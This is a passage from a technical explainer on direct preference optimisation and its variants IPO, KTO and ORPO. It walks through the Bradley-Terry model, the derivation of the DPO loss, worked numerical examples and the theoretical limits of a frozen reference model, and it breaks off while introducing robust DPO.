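# Direct preference optimisation and its variants IPO, KTO and ORPO: trade-offs and the limits of a frozen reference

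## What do direct preference methods do, and what do they replace?

Direct preference methods train a language model on judgements of which of two responses is better, or of whether a single response is good. They need no separate model of those judgements and no reinforcement learning. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). Among the variants that soon followed, identity preference optimisation (IPO) guards against overfitting when the labels look nearly certain. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) needs only good-or-bad labels on single responses, and odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) combines preference training with the ordinary fine-tuning that usually comes before it.

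DPO, IPO, KTO and ORPO are alternatives to an older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They take most of their vocabulary from RLHF, and all but ORPO keep its reference model, which is used to measure how far the new model has diverged from it during training.

### Log-probabilities and fine-tuning

A language model takes a text as input and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, each one conditional on the prompt and on the tokens already in place. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, start from this product. Since it is tiny for any response of normal length, practitioners work with its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

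log π(y | x) = log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + log π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) + …

Here x is the prompt, y is the response and π is the policy, the reinforcement-learning term for the model in training, treated as a probability distribution over responses. Log-probabilities are never positive, and a value closer to zero means a more probable response. A response of 20 tokens with a log-probability of −42 averages −2.1 per token, or a probability of about 12% for each token. The probability of that exact response is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁹. Differences between log-probabilities are more informative than such absolute figures. For example, a response at −40 is e², or about 7.4, times as probable as one at −42. Each extra token adds a term that is zero or negative, so long responses tend to have low log-probabilities whatever their quality.

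Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the log-probability of example responses, token by token. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the standard recipe, was fine-tuned this way on about 13,000 prompts with answers written by hired labellers (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). SFT gives the model answers to imitate but doesn't show it which of two fluent answers is worse. Good demonstrations are also laborious to write, and people often find it easier to compare two answers than to compose one.

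### From comparisons to rewards

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one that a judge marked as better (the chosen response) and one marked as worse (the rejected response). The judge can be a person or another AI model. Ziegler and colleagues chose comparisons after finding that people struggled to give consistent scores on an absolute scale. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank four to nine responses to each prompt, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs.

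Judges disagree, however. The labellers who produced the InstructGPT training data agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. A training method therefore needs an account of choice that leaves room for chance, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that each response has a hidden score, its reward r, and that the gap between two rewards fixes how often a judge will choose one response over the other:

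P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give each response a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the response with the higher reward a 73% chance, a gap of 2 gives it 88% and a gap of 4 gives it 98%. No finite gap gives certainty. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change these chances, so comparisons can show how much better one response is than another but never how good either is by itself. The model is also a strong assumption about people, because it gives each response a single number and so cannot represent circular preferences, in which judges mostly prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

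### The reward model and PPO

RLHF begins with SFT and then fits a reward model to the preference pairs. The reward model is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model whose last layer returns one number instead of token probabilities. Training minimises −log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) ), averaged over the pairs, which is equivalent to maximising the likelihood of the observed choices under the Bradley-Terry model. The trained reward model is a useful but rough proxy for labellers' preferences. In a test by Ouyang and colleagues, reward models predicted 72% of the choices made by labellers whose data they were trained on and 70% of those made by other labellers, roughly the rate at which the labellers agreed with each other.

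The last stage trains the policy to earn high reward without straying too far from where it began:

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

E is the average over prompts and over responses that the policy generates. π_ref is the reference policy, normally a frozen copy of the SFT model. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from π_ref. One can estimate it by sampling responses from the policy and averaging log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) over them. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

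The setting β (beta) determines how heavily the objective penalises the policy for moving away from the reference. At β = 0.1, ten units of KL divergence cancel out one point of reward. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference, even when moving further away would increase reward.

Without the penalty, training would exploit the reward model's mistakes, because its scores become unreliable on text very different from what it was trained on. Ziegler and colleagues found that policies allowed to move further from the reference model reached higher reward but wrote less natural text. This is called over-optimisation, where the training objective keeps improving while the responses get worse. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty preserves variety, since a policy trained only to maximise reward could collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

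Ordinary gradient descent cannot optimise this objective directly, because a response is a string of discrete tokens that the policy has sampled, and one cannot differentiate through the sampling. That is why the pipeline needs reinforcement learning. The standard algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which runs as a loop:

1. The policy generates responses to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model scores them, and the reference supplies the log-probabilities for the KL penalty.
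3. A further model, the critic, estimates how much reward to expect from each point in a response, so that the update can favour tokens that turned out better than expected.
4. PPO updates the policy, clipping the change so that no single step moves it far, and the loop begins again with new responses.

The data in this loop are on-policy, meaning the responses come from the current policy. Offline data are responses collected before training began. RLHF can combine the two, with a reward model built from old comparisons and a policy that learns from fresh samples. Ziegler and colleagues also tested whether the comparisons themselves should be fresh. They compared a policy whose reward model kept receiving new comparisons with one whose reward model had seen only samples from the original model. Labellers preferred the first policy's summaries of Reddit posts 71% of the time. On simpler tasks,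 such as continuing a text in a cheerful style, fresh comparisons made no difference. Direct methods in their basic form use only offline pairs, often with responses from other models.

### Why people looked for a way round it

Sampling takes up much of the running time in RLHF, because a model must generate a response one token at a time but can process a finished response in a single pass. *RLHFSpec* (2025) puts generation at more than 68% of the running time. Responses are long in reinforcement learning for reasoning models, and *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) collects measurements that put generation at about 70% to over 90% of each training step, though the figures for the paper's own runs were 49% and 58%. Because every update changes the policy, the samples soon become outdated and the trainer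 has to generate new ones.

PPO also keeps at least four models in memory: the policy, the reference, the reward model and the critic. *Efficient RLHF* (Santacroce, Lu and colleagues, 2023) found that PPO needs more than three times the memory of SFT. The paper estimated that fully training a 7-billion-parameter model would take 220 gigabytes, when a high-end graphics processor held 80.

PPO training can also be unstable. In the experiments behind *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023), PPO runs could collapse despite prior fine-tuning and a KL penalty. The researchers ran the final configuration with three random seeds and kept the best models. The critic was a likely cause, since its error rose sharply before the collapse or at the same time. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) describes a milder failure in which the policy gets stuck in fixed patterns of text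 under plain PPO. Santacroce and colleagues saw a similar failure on StackExchange questions, where several of their models learned to repeat their own answers.

Some of these complaints apply less today. Santacroce and colleagues brought PPO's memory use below that of full SFT by training small add-on weights instead of the whole network. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a newer algorithm, removes the critic, as *RPEG* (2026) explains, and judges each response against others to the same prompt. Both approaches still need compute to sample responses. In the spring of 2023, however, all the difficulties applied at once, and Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF that many groups were then struggling to reproduce the pipeline in the open. Most open models called "aligned" had only been through SFT.

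DPO replaces the reward model and the reinforcement learning with a single loss (the quantity that training minimises), computed directly on preference pairs. The trainer generates no text and uses only the log-probabilities that the policy and the reference assign to existing responses.

### A worked pair

One invented example will serve throughout. A prompt has two responses, each 20 tokens long, and training is partly done.

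| | Under the reference | Under the policy | Log-ratio (policy minus reference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response | −42 | −41 | +1 |
| Rejected response | −40 | −43 | −3 |
| Margin (chosen minus rejected) | −2 | 2 | 4 |

The reference margin is −42 − (−40) = −2, so the starting model gave the rejected response about 7.4 times the probability of the chosen one. The policy margin is −41 − (−43) = 2, so the chosen response is more probable after training. The relative margin is the policy margin minus the reference margin, 2 − (−2) = 4, and it measures how far the policy has moved in the right direction since training began. Subtracting the rejected response's log-ratio from the chosen one's gives the same figure, 1 − (−3) = 4. An exact copy of the reference would have a relative margin of 0 on any pair.

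The KL penalty averages these same log-ratios. In PPO with β = 0.1, the penalty would subtract 0.1 from the reward of the chosen response, which the policy already makes more likely than the reference does, and add 0.3 to the reward of the rejected one. DPO and IPO apply no such penalty during training. They train on the relative margin, and the reference enters only through its own margin of −2. Since the pairs and the reference don't change during training, a trainer can compute the reference's margin once and store it.

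### The data and tests that recur

Much of the evidence on these methods comes from one dataset and three tests.

- **UltraFeedback**, by Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), holds 63,967 instructions with four responses each, drawn from a pool of 17 models and scored by GPT-4; researchers turn the scores into preference pairs.
- **AlpacaEval 2** puts 805 instructions to a model, and GPT-4 Turbo judges the answers against its own. The length-controlled win rate, which Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues added in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), estimates by regression how often the model would win if both answers were equally long. The correction matters: merely asking GPT-4 Turbo for more detail had lifted its raw win rate from 50% to 64%.
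- **Arena-Hard**, by Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), uses 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between anonymous models, and has a language model judge each answer against a baseline model's.
- **GSM8K**, by Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), contains 8,500 school mathematics problems that take two to eight steps to solve. It is the only one of the four with answers that can be right or wrong independently of a judge's taste.

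## How does DPO turn a reinforcement learning problem into a classification loss?

RLHF uses reinforcement learning to search for the best policy, but for any reward function, a short formula gives the policy that best balances reward against the KL penalty. Rafailov and colleagues inverted this formula to express a reward function for which a given policy is best. One can therefore fit the policy directly to the comparisons, as though it were the reward model. Training becomes a classification problem in which the policy has to predict which response in each pair the judge chose.

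### The best policy for a given reward

Since the KL divergence is an average log-ratio over the policy's own responses, the whole RLHF objective fits inside one average:

maximise E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ]

Dividing by −β turns the maximum into a minimum. Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), the reward can then move inside the log-ratio:

minimise E[ log( π(y | x) / ( π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) ) ) ]

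This is almost a KL divergence between the policy and the denominator. The denominator is not yet a probability distribution, because its values over all possible responses need not add up to 1. Dividing each value by their total repairs that:

Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), summed over every possible response y

The total Z(x), the partition function, depends on the prompt, the reference and the reward but not on the policy. Bringing it in shifts the objective by log Z(x), a constant as far as the policy is concerned. The rest is a true KL divergence, which falls to zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore

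π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Each response keeps its reference probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, and Z rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose a prompt had only three possible responses:

| Response | Reward | Reference | Best policy, β = 10 | Best policy, β = 1 | Best policy, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 50% | 46% | 18% | 4% |
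| B | 1 | 30% | 31% | 29% | 16% |
| C | 2 | 20% | 23% | 53% | 80% |

As β falls, the best policy concentrates on the response with the highest reward. A response with zero probability under the reference still has zero probability under the best policy, whatever its reward.

Researchers had known this formula for years, but it was of little practical use because Z is a sum over every response the model could produce. For 20-token responses and a vocabulary of 50,000, the sum has about 10⁹⁴ terms.

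### From the policy back to the reward

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of its best policy:

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

The intractable Z is still there. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the gap between two rewards for the same prompt, and β log Z(x) is the same for both responses. In the subtraction it cancels:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( β log( π*(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x) ) − β log( π*(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x) ) )

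Nobody knows π*, so DPO puts the trainable policy π in its place and maximises the likelihood of the judges' choices, just as one would when fitting a reward model. The difference of log-ratios is the relative margin, so the loss on one pair is

loss = −log σ( β × relative margin )

This is the reward model's loss from RLHF with r replaced by β times the log-ratio, which Rafailov and colleagues call the implicit reward. Their paper is subtitled "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model".

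Rafailov and colleagues prove that every reward has an equivalent of the form β log(π/π_ref), as long as the reference gives every response a probability above zero. Two rewards are equivalent if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt, because adding such an amount changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy. Each set of equivalent rewards contains exactly one of this form, the one for which Z equals 1. The same cancellation works for rankings of more than two responses under the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to longer lists.

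*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes two other methods from the same period as DPO that also avoid reinforcement learning, SLiC-HF and RRHF. SLiC-HF penalises the policy unless the chosen response's log-probability exceeds the rejected one's by a fixed amount. RRHF applies a similar penalty to ranked lists, with log-probabilities averaged over length. Both add a term that trains the policy to imitate good responses. Neither loss contains a reference policy, whereas DPO's loss has one that comes from the KL penalty.

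### What one training step does

The gradient of the loss shows how an update changes the policy. Writing r̂ for the implicit reward, it is

gradient = −β · σ( r̂(rejected) − r̂(chosen) ) · [ ∇ log π(chosen) − ∇ log π(rejected) ]

Training moves against the gradient, so the bracket raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor σ(…) sets how hard the update pushes. It is the probability, according to the implicit reward, that the judge would have picked the other response. A pair that the implicit reward ranks wrongly gets a weight above one half, and a pair it ranks correctly gets less. (The appendix of the original paper prints the two rewards in this factor the wrong way round. Its main text and Lambert's line-by-line derivation have the right order.)

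On the example pair, the relative margin is 4. With β = 0.1:

- The implicit rewards are 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 for the chosen response and 0.1 × (−3) = −0.3 for the rejected one, a gap of 0.4.
- The predicted chance that a judge chooses the better response is σ(0.4), or about 0.60.
- The loss is −log 0.60, or about 0.51.
- The gradient weight is σ(−0.4), or about 0.40.

Before the first update, the relative margin is 0, the loss is about 0.69 and the weight is 0.5 on every pair, including pairs where the reference model gives the rejected response a much higher probability. If training had moved the example pair 4 units in the wrong direction, the weight would have risen to 0.60. As the relative margin grows, the weight shrinks towards zero, which can become a problem in a long training run.

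The reference's log-probabilities are constants, so they drop out of the bracket and affect the gradient only through the weight. An experiment by Rafailov and colleagues suggests how much this weight matters. They trained a model with an "unlikelihood" loss, which raises the chosen response and lowers the rejected one without any such weighting, and its summaries of Reddit posts consisted largely of the word "when". That loss keeps pushing a rejected response down even after it has become improbable enough. The DPO loss eases off, but it constrains only the gap between the two log-probabilities, so both can still fall together.

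β appears twice in the gradient, once as a multiplier and once inside the weight. At β = 0.5, the value that the DPO paper used for summarisation, the example pair would have a scaled margin of 2, a loss of 0.13 and a weight of only 0.12. A larger β makes the loss treat a small departure from the reference as sufficient. The usual reading of β as the strength of the KL penalty needs a qualification, however. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) shows that the data can pin down only a ratio between the penalty's strength and the amount of noise in the judges' choices. A β of 0.1 could stand for a weak penalty with fairly consistent judges or for a stronger penalty with erratic ones, unless one fixes the scale of the reward by some other means.

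Lambert notes that in DPO, the dataset and β together fix how far the optimal policy is from the reference. An RLHF run instead measures the KL penalty on fresh samples, and some runs adjust the penalty's strength during training.

### What the reference costs

The loss takes four log-probabilities per preference pair, two from the policy and two from the reference model. There are two ways to get the reference model's log-probabilities.

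The trainer can keep the reference in memory and run it on every batch. At two bytes per weight, a reference with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes. It needs no gradients or optimiser state, so it uses much less memory than the policy in training. It does need a forward pass through each response, which adds about a third to the computation of a training step, since a backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward one.

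Alternatively, each pair's reference margin can be computed and stored before training. With one pair for each UltraFeedback instruction, the margins occupy about a quarter of a megabyte. The reference model can then be removed from memory, and further passes over the data require no more reference computation.

Either way, DPO needs at most two models, half as many as standard PPO.

### The first experiments

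Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks in 2023, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. In the most controlled task, GPT-2-large continued the opening words of film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier served as the true reward, which let the researchers measure how much reward each policy gained for a given KL divergence. They sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and used the classifier to label all six pairs. Over 22 training runs with different methods and settings, DPO reached the highest reward at every level of divergence. It also beat a version of PPO trained on the classifier's scores.

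The second task was to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 judged DPO's summaries better than human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO at its best sampling temperature (the setting that controls how random the output is). PPO's results also fell more at high temperatures. On news articles, which neither policy had trained on, the figures were 36% for DPO and 26% for PPO.

Human raters preferred DPO's summaries of the Reddit posts to PPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred DPO's in 54% of cases when prompted for a concise summary and 47% when not. The human raters agreed with one another on just 65% of these comparisons, so DPO's lead was real but modest.

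For dialogue, the researchers used 170,000 conversations collected by Anthropic and the model Pythia-2.8B. They had no SFT model to start from, so they made a reference by fine-tuning Pythia on the chosen responses. Among the methods that need little compute, only DPO produced answers that GPT-4 preferred to the chosen responses in the dataset. DPO also matched or beat best-of-128, which needs much more compute because it generates 128 answers and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. The researchers did not properly test PPO on dialogue. The one public PPO model they tried did no better than the untuned Pythia, and they treated best-of-128 as a rough stand-in for PPO.

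These results showed that DPO could replace PPO, as practised at the time, on small models. Wide adoption came a little later because, as Lambert recalls, people didn't find data and settings that worked until about autumn 2023. He says models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 then prompted a lot of open research.

### What the equivalence with reinforcement learning assumes

Under ideal conditions, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is π*, the same policy that ideal RLHF would reach. Even π* doesn't rank every pair correctly. Its margin on a pair is the reference margin plus the reward gap divided by β. The example pair is pessimistic, meaning that the reference gives the rejected response the higher probability, with a margin of −2. Suppose the true reward gap were 0.1, so that judges chose the better response only 52% of the time. With β = 0.1, π* would have a margin of −2 + 1 = −1 and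 would still give the worse response the higher probability.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, take such cases as evidence that the equivalence holds only if π* prefers the chosen response on every pair. That condition is stronger than the derivation needs, because the reward formula is valid whichever response π* prefers. With unlimited data, DPO would arrive at the same mistaken margin of −1 as RLHF. The paper's second point, which is more useful in practice, is that the DPO loss can fall on a pair while the policy still favours the rejected response, because the loss measures progress relative to the reference.

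DPO can reach π* only if the judges' preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the policy can represent π*, the data cover the relevant responses, and training finds the minimum of the loss.

#### Preferences that no single score can explain

Under Bradley-Terry, the log-odds of a preference (the natural logarithm of the chance of choosing one response divided by the chance of choosing the other) equal the difference between the two responses' rewards. The log-odds of A over C must therefore equal the log-odds of A over B plus those of B over C. If judges choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, both log-odds are about 1, so the log-odds of A over C should be about 2, which means judges should choose A 88% of the time. If they choose A over C only 73% of the time, no set of rewards fits all three rates, even though the ranking contains no cycle.

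Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, measure this mismatch by summing the log-odds around a triangle of responses, here 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and averaging the square of that sum over many triangles. This average, called triangle-curl, is zero exactly when Bradley-Terry holds. With a large enough network, the best loss that DPO can reach exceeds the ideal by at most 1/24 of the triangle-curl. A triangle-curl of 1 would add at most about 0.04 to the loss, compared with the 0.69 loss of a policy that has learned nothing. If the preference probabilities stay away from 0 and 1 and the scores are bounded, there is also a floor on the loss that a larger network cannot get below. A conventional reward model, which gives each response a single score, has the same limitation, so this is no reason to choose RLHF over DPO.

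A model can have a small average loss and still rank responses wrongly, especially when the judges disagree. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) notes that enough comparisons from one Bradley-Terry judge reveal that judge's values up to a constant, but that this is not guaranteed for a mixture of judges. The outcome can then depend on which responses are in the data. In an example from *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), raising one response's share of the data from 2% to 4% reverses DPO's preference between two other responses.

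#### A policy that cannot represent the optimum

The derivation treats the probability of every response as freely adjustable. A real network has far fewer weights than there are possible responses, so changing one probability changes others. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show the consequences with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. Their policy has a single adjustable number θ, and the probabilities are proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. θ starts at 0, where each response has probability one third. Making the first response more likely then makes the second, the best one, less likely.

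Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third responses. The first usually wins, so DPO increases θ to fit those choices. With β = 10, it settles near θ = 0.1, where the first response has a probability of 37% and the probability of the best response has dropped to 30%. Average reward falls from 1 to about 0.97. Reinforcement learning with the true reward would decrease θ, and so would DPO if most of the comparisons were between the first two responses. The failure occurs even with unlimited, correctly generated Bradley-Terry data and perfect optimisation.

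A policy with one parameter is an extreme case, and nobody has measured how strong the same effect is in large models. Gopalan and colleagues provide some indirect evidence with AuxDPO, their alternative to DPO, which adds an adjustable number for each response in the data. These numbers can account for the part of the reward that the policy cannot represent. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Accuracy was 25% before training, 27% after DPO and 39% after AuxDPO. The gain fits their diagnosis, but the added numbers may also help by reducing the pressure on the policy to fit every pair.

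RLHF has a weak point of its own, since its reward model can be too limited to represent the true reward. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, work out who wins with unlimited data and perfect optimisation:

| | Policy can represent the optimum | Policy cannot represent it |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward model can represent the true reward** | RLHF and DPO tie | RLHF does as well or better |
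| **Reward model cannot represent it** | DPO does as well or better | Either can win |

Small experiments with GPT-2-large agreed with the table. When the researchers froze half of the policy's layers, RLHF came out ahead, and when they restricted the reward model instead, DPO did. (They used a version of DPO that trains on fresh samples.)

Shi and colleagues find that a separate reward model has a further advantage when data is limited. It only has to score finished responses, whereas a policy must assign a probability to each token, and the right probability depends on how good the likely continuations are. A simple reward can therefore require a complicated policy. In a two-token task that they constructed, only k of d features affect the reward. With n comparisons, the error of a suitable reward model shrinks in proportion to k log d / n, while DPO's can shrink no faster than d / n. If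 100 of 10,000 features matter, the first figure is about eleven times smaller, ignoring constants. The proof covers only this artificial task, but tests with 1,000 to 9,000 real pairs also favoured the separate reward model.

Other work also finds that implicit rewards tend to be inaccurate on new responses. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) investigates why they often generalise worse than explicit ones. *RMGAP* (2026) tests reward models on diverse preferences. On its benchmark, the implicit reward of an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model trained with DPO averaged 55.4, while a dedicated Skywork reward model of the same size averaged 68.0. The two had different training data, so the method may account for only part of the gap.

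#### Responses that the data leave out

The DPO loss depends only on the responses in the dataset, which are a tiny fraction of what the policy can produce. In the example pair, the two responses together have a probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ under the policy. Two policies with the same relative margins on every training pair have the same loss, even if one has moved most of its probability to a response that no one judged. In RLHF, their KL penalties would differ sharply, because RLHF computes the penalty on the policy's own samples.

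Song and colleagues argued in 2024 that DPO therefore needs a strong coverage condition. Under this condition, no policy that training could reach may give any response more than some fixed multiple of its reference probability. Gopalan and colleagues point out that coverage alone is not enough, because DPO fails on their three-response example even though it satisfies the condition with a multiple of 3. When the pairs come from another model, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fine-tuning the reference on the chosen responses, as they did for dialogue. This is only a partial remedy, because it brings the reference closer to the data but adds no information about responses outside the data.

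#### Training that stops short of the optimum

The equivalence assumes that both methods optimise perfectly, which neither does in practice. Shi and colleagues attribute DPO's early win on film reviews to PPO's weak reward model, which started from GPT-2-large and was trained for only three epochs. That can explain why DPO beat ordinary PPO, but not why it also beat the PPO runs that used the classifier's true scores. No policy can do better on the KL-penalised objective than its exact optimum. Those runs must therefore have fallen short of it, so part of DPO's original advantage was that its loss was easier to optimise.

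If each pair is judged only once, every preference looks certain in the data, and DPO's loss on a pair keeps falling as the pair's relative margin grows. The loss then has no minimum at any finite margin, although the theory relies on one. IPO aims to prevent the resulting overfitting.

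## What does IPO change when preference labels are noisy or one-sided?

If judges always prefer one response to another, the reward gap that fits their choices is infinite. DPO's best policy then gives the losing response a probability of zero at any β, because an infinite gap divided by β is still infinite. Azar, Rowland and colleagues analysed this weakness in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2024) and proposed IPO as a remedy.

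Unanimous judges may be rare, but a pair judged only once has the same effect. Suppose judges would split 60 to 40 on the example pair. Given many judgements, DPO with β = 0.1 would settle at a relative margin of about 4.1, where it predicts a 60% preference. The example policy's margin is already 4. But a single judgement enters the data as a 100 to 0 split, so DPO keeps widening the margin. There is a 40% chance that the judgement favours the worse response, in which case DPO widens the margin in the wrong direction.

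RLHF faces the same infinite reward gap in theory. Azar and colleagues argue that it suffers less in practice because reward models underfit such data, partly through deliberate regularisation, so the rewards stay finite and the KL penalty still constrains the policy. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model, although stopping training early can partly replace it.

### A bounded measure of preference

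Azar and colleagues start from a more general objective:

maximise E[ Ψ( P(y preferred to y′) ) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

The policy generates y, while y′ comes from μ, the distribution that supplied the responses in the dataset. Ψ (psi) is any function that never decreases as the preference probability rises. (The paper writes τ for β.)

DPO corresponds to the log-odds, Ψ(q) = log( q / (1 − q) ). If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the log-odds of a preference equal r(y) − r(y′), and averaging over y′ leaves r(y) minus a constant, so the optimum is the same as for RLHF. But log-odds have no upper limit, and raising a preference from 99% to 99.9% increases them as much as raising one from 50% to 91%.

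IPO is named after the identity function it uses, Ψ(q) = q. The policy now maximises its average win rate against μ, minus the KL penalty. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds only 0.009 to the objective, while going from 50% to 91% adds 0.41. Win rates can differ by at most 1, so the reward cannot overwhelm the penalty.

IPO doesn't assume the Bradley-Terry model, but it still gives each response a single score, its win rate. These scores need not reproduce the preference on every pair. A response's win rate depends on the responses it is compared with, and *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) gives a formula for IPO's optimum that includes the sampling distribution as well as the preferences and the reference. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) defines the reward as the win rate against the reference, which matches the win rate against the dataset's responses only if the reference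 generated them.

### From the objective to a target margin

The best policy has the same form as in RLHF, with the win rate w(y) in place of the reward: π*(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(w(y)/β). For any two responses, the normalising constant cancels and leaves

relative margin of π* = ( w(y) − w(y′) ) / β

If the win rates were known, one could fit a policy to this equation by least squares. Azar and colleagues prove that a single judgement, coded as 1 if the judge chose y and 0 otherwise, can replace the difference in win rates because the squared error changes only by a constant on average. The proof requires that both responses come independently from the same distribution, which they do not when researchers pair the best and worst of several answers.

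Each pair then enters the loss in both orders. With m for the relative margin, the chosen response listed first has a target of 1/β, and the reverse order has a target of 0:

½ [ (m − 1/β)² + m² ] = ( m − 1/(2β) )² + constant

Dropping the constant gives the IPO loss:

loss = ( relative margin − 1/(2β) )²

With β = 0.1, IPO's target margin is 5. (*One Goal, Many Challenges* (2025) puts β² in the denominator, which would make the target 50.) The example pair has a relative margin of 4, so its loss is 1 and the next update widens the margin. At a margin of 6 the loss is also 1, but the update narrows the margin by lowering the chosen response's log-probability and raising the rejected one's. DPO would still widen the margin there, with a gradient weight of 0.35. With β = 0.5, IPO's target is only 1, and the example pair's margin is 3 above it.

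If many judges vote on a pair and the policy can fit that pair freely, the two losses lead to very different margins at β = 0.1:

| Judges choosing the better response | DPO's best relative margin | IPO's best relative margin |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 | 1 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 3 |
| 99% | 46 | 4.9 |
| 100% | infinite | 5 |

A pair with only one vote always falls in the bottom row, so IPO cannot distinguish a 60–40 pair from a unanimous one any better than DPO can. For the 60–40 pair, its target margin is 5 when the right margin would be 1, but unlike DPO, it does not push the margin past its target.

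### The bandit experiments

Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on bandit problems in which the policy chooses among a few fixed responses with no prompt. With two responses, A and B, a uniform reference and judges who always prefer A, DPO's optimum gives A 100% probability at every β. IPO's optimum gives A 99.3% at β = 0.1, 62% at β = 1 and 51% at β = 10.

They then trained policies for 18,000 steps on three judgements, in which A beat B, B beat C and A beat C. DPO converged on A at every β they tried, in all ten repetitions. IPO stayed closer to the uniform reference as β grew. Solving its loss for β = 1 gives probabilities of about 45%, 32% and 23% for A, B and C.

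Two further experiments are less convincing. One is meant to show that DPO eliminates a response, C, that never wins, while IPO keeps it. But the printed data contain only one vote for A over B and one for B over A. Neither loss depends on C with these data, so the description seems to be missing a comparison.

The other uses four responses. D beats each of the others 75% of the time, while A beats B 99% of the time and loses to C and D 75% of the time. At β = 0.1 IPO chose D and DPO chose A, which Azar and colleagues attribute to A's lopsided record against B. Yet if every pair appears equally often, a Bradley-Terry fit also ranks responses by average win rate, and D's is 69% against A's 50%. Uneven sampling or unfinished training might explain the result, but the choice of Ψ cannot do so alone. (Uneven sampling can mislead IPO too. If nearly all the opponents were B, A would have the highest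 win rate.)

### What the target margin doesn't control

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) argues that IPO resolves DPO's over-optimisation because its preferences are bounded, unlike DPO's implicit reward. That describes the objective fairly, but the loss on a finite dataset constrains the policy less. Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024), in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, point out that IPO controls the ratio between two responses' probabilities but not how far either moves from the reference. With a target margin of 5, for example, the loss would be zero if the chosen response had a log-ratio of −20 and the rejected one −25, although both would be more than 400 million times less likely than under the reference.

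Azar and colleagues prove that IPO has a unique optimum if the data cover every response the reference model can produce. Their appendix gives an example with three responses in which leaving one out of the data produces infinitely many optima. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that IPO can also reach zero loss on a pair and still rank it in the wrong order, if the pair's reference margin is below −1/(2β).

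The same β can also have quite different effects in different implementations, because they don't all compute the margin the same way. The published formula uses the log-probability of the whole response, but some code, including Hugging Face's widely used TRL library, divides it by the number of tokens for IPO. The example pair, with 20 tokens per response, would then have a relative margin of 0.2 instead of 4. A target of 5 per token corresponds to 100 for the whole response, so β would have to be 2 to bring the total back to 5.

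### Methods that model wrong labels

IPO limits how far any label can push the policy, but it contains no estimate of how often labels are wrong. Conservative DPO (cDPO) and robust DPO (rDPO) do. Both assume that a random fraction ε of the labels, below one half, has been flipped. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, introduced rDPO and credit cDPO to a 2023 note by Mitchell. Let L be the DPO loss on a pair as labelled and L′ the loss with the label reversed:

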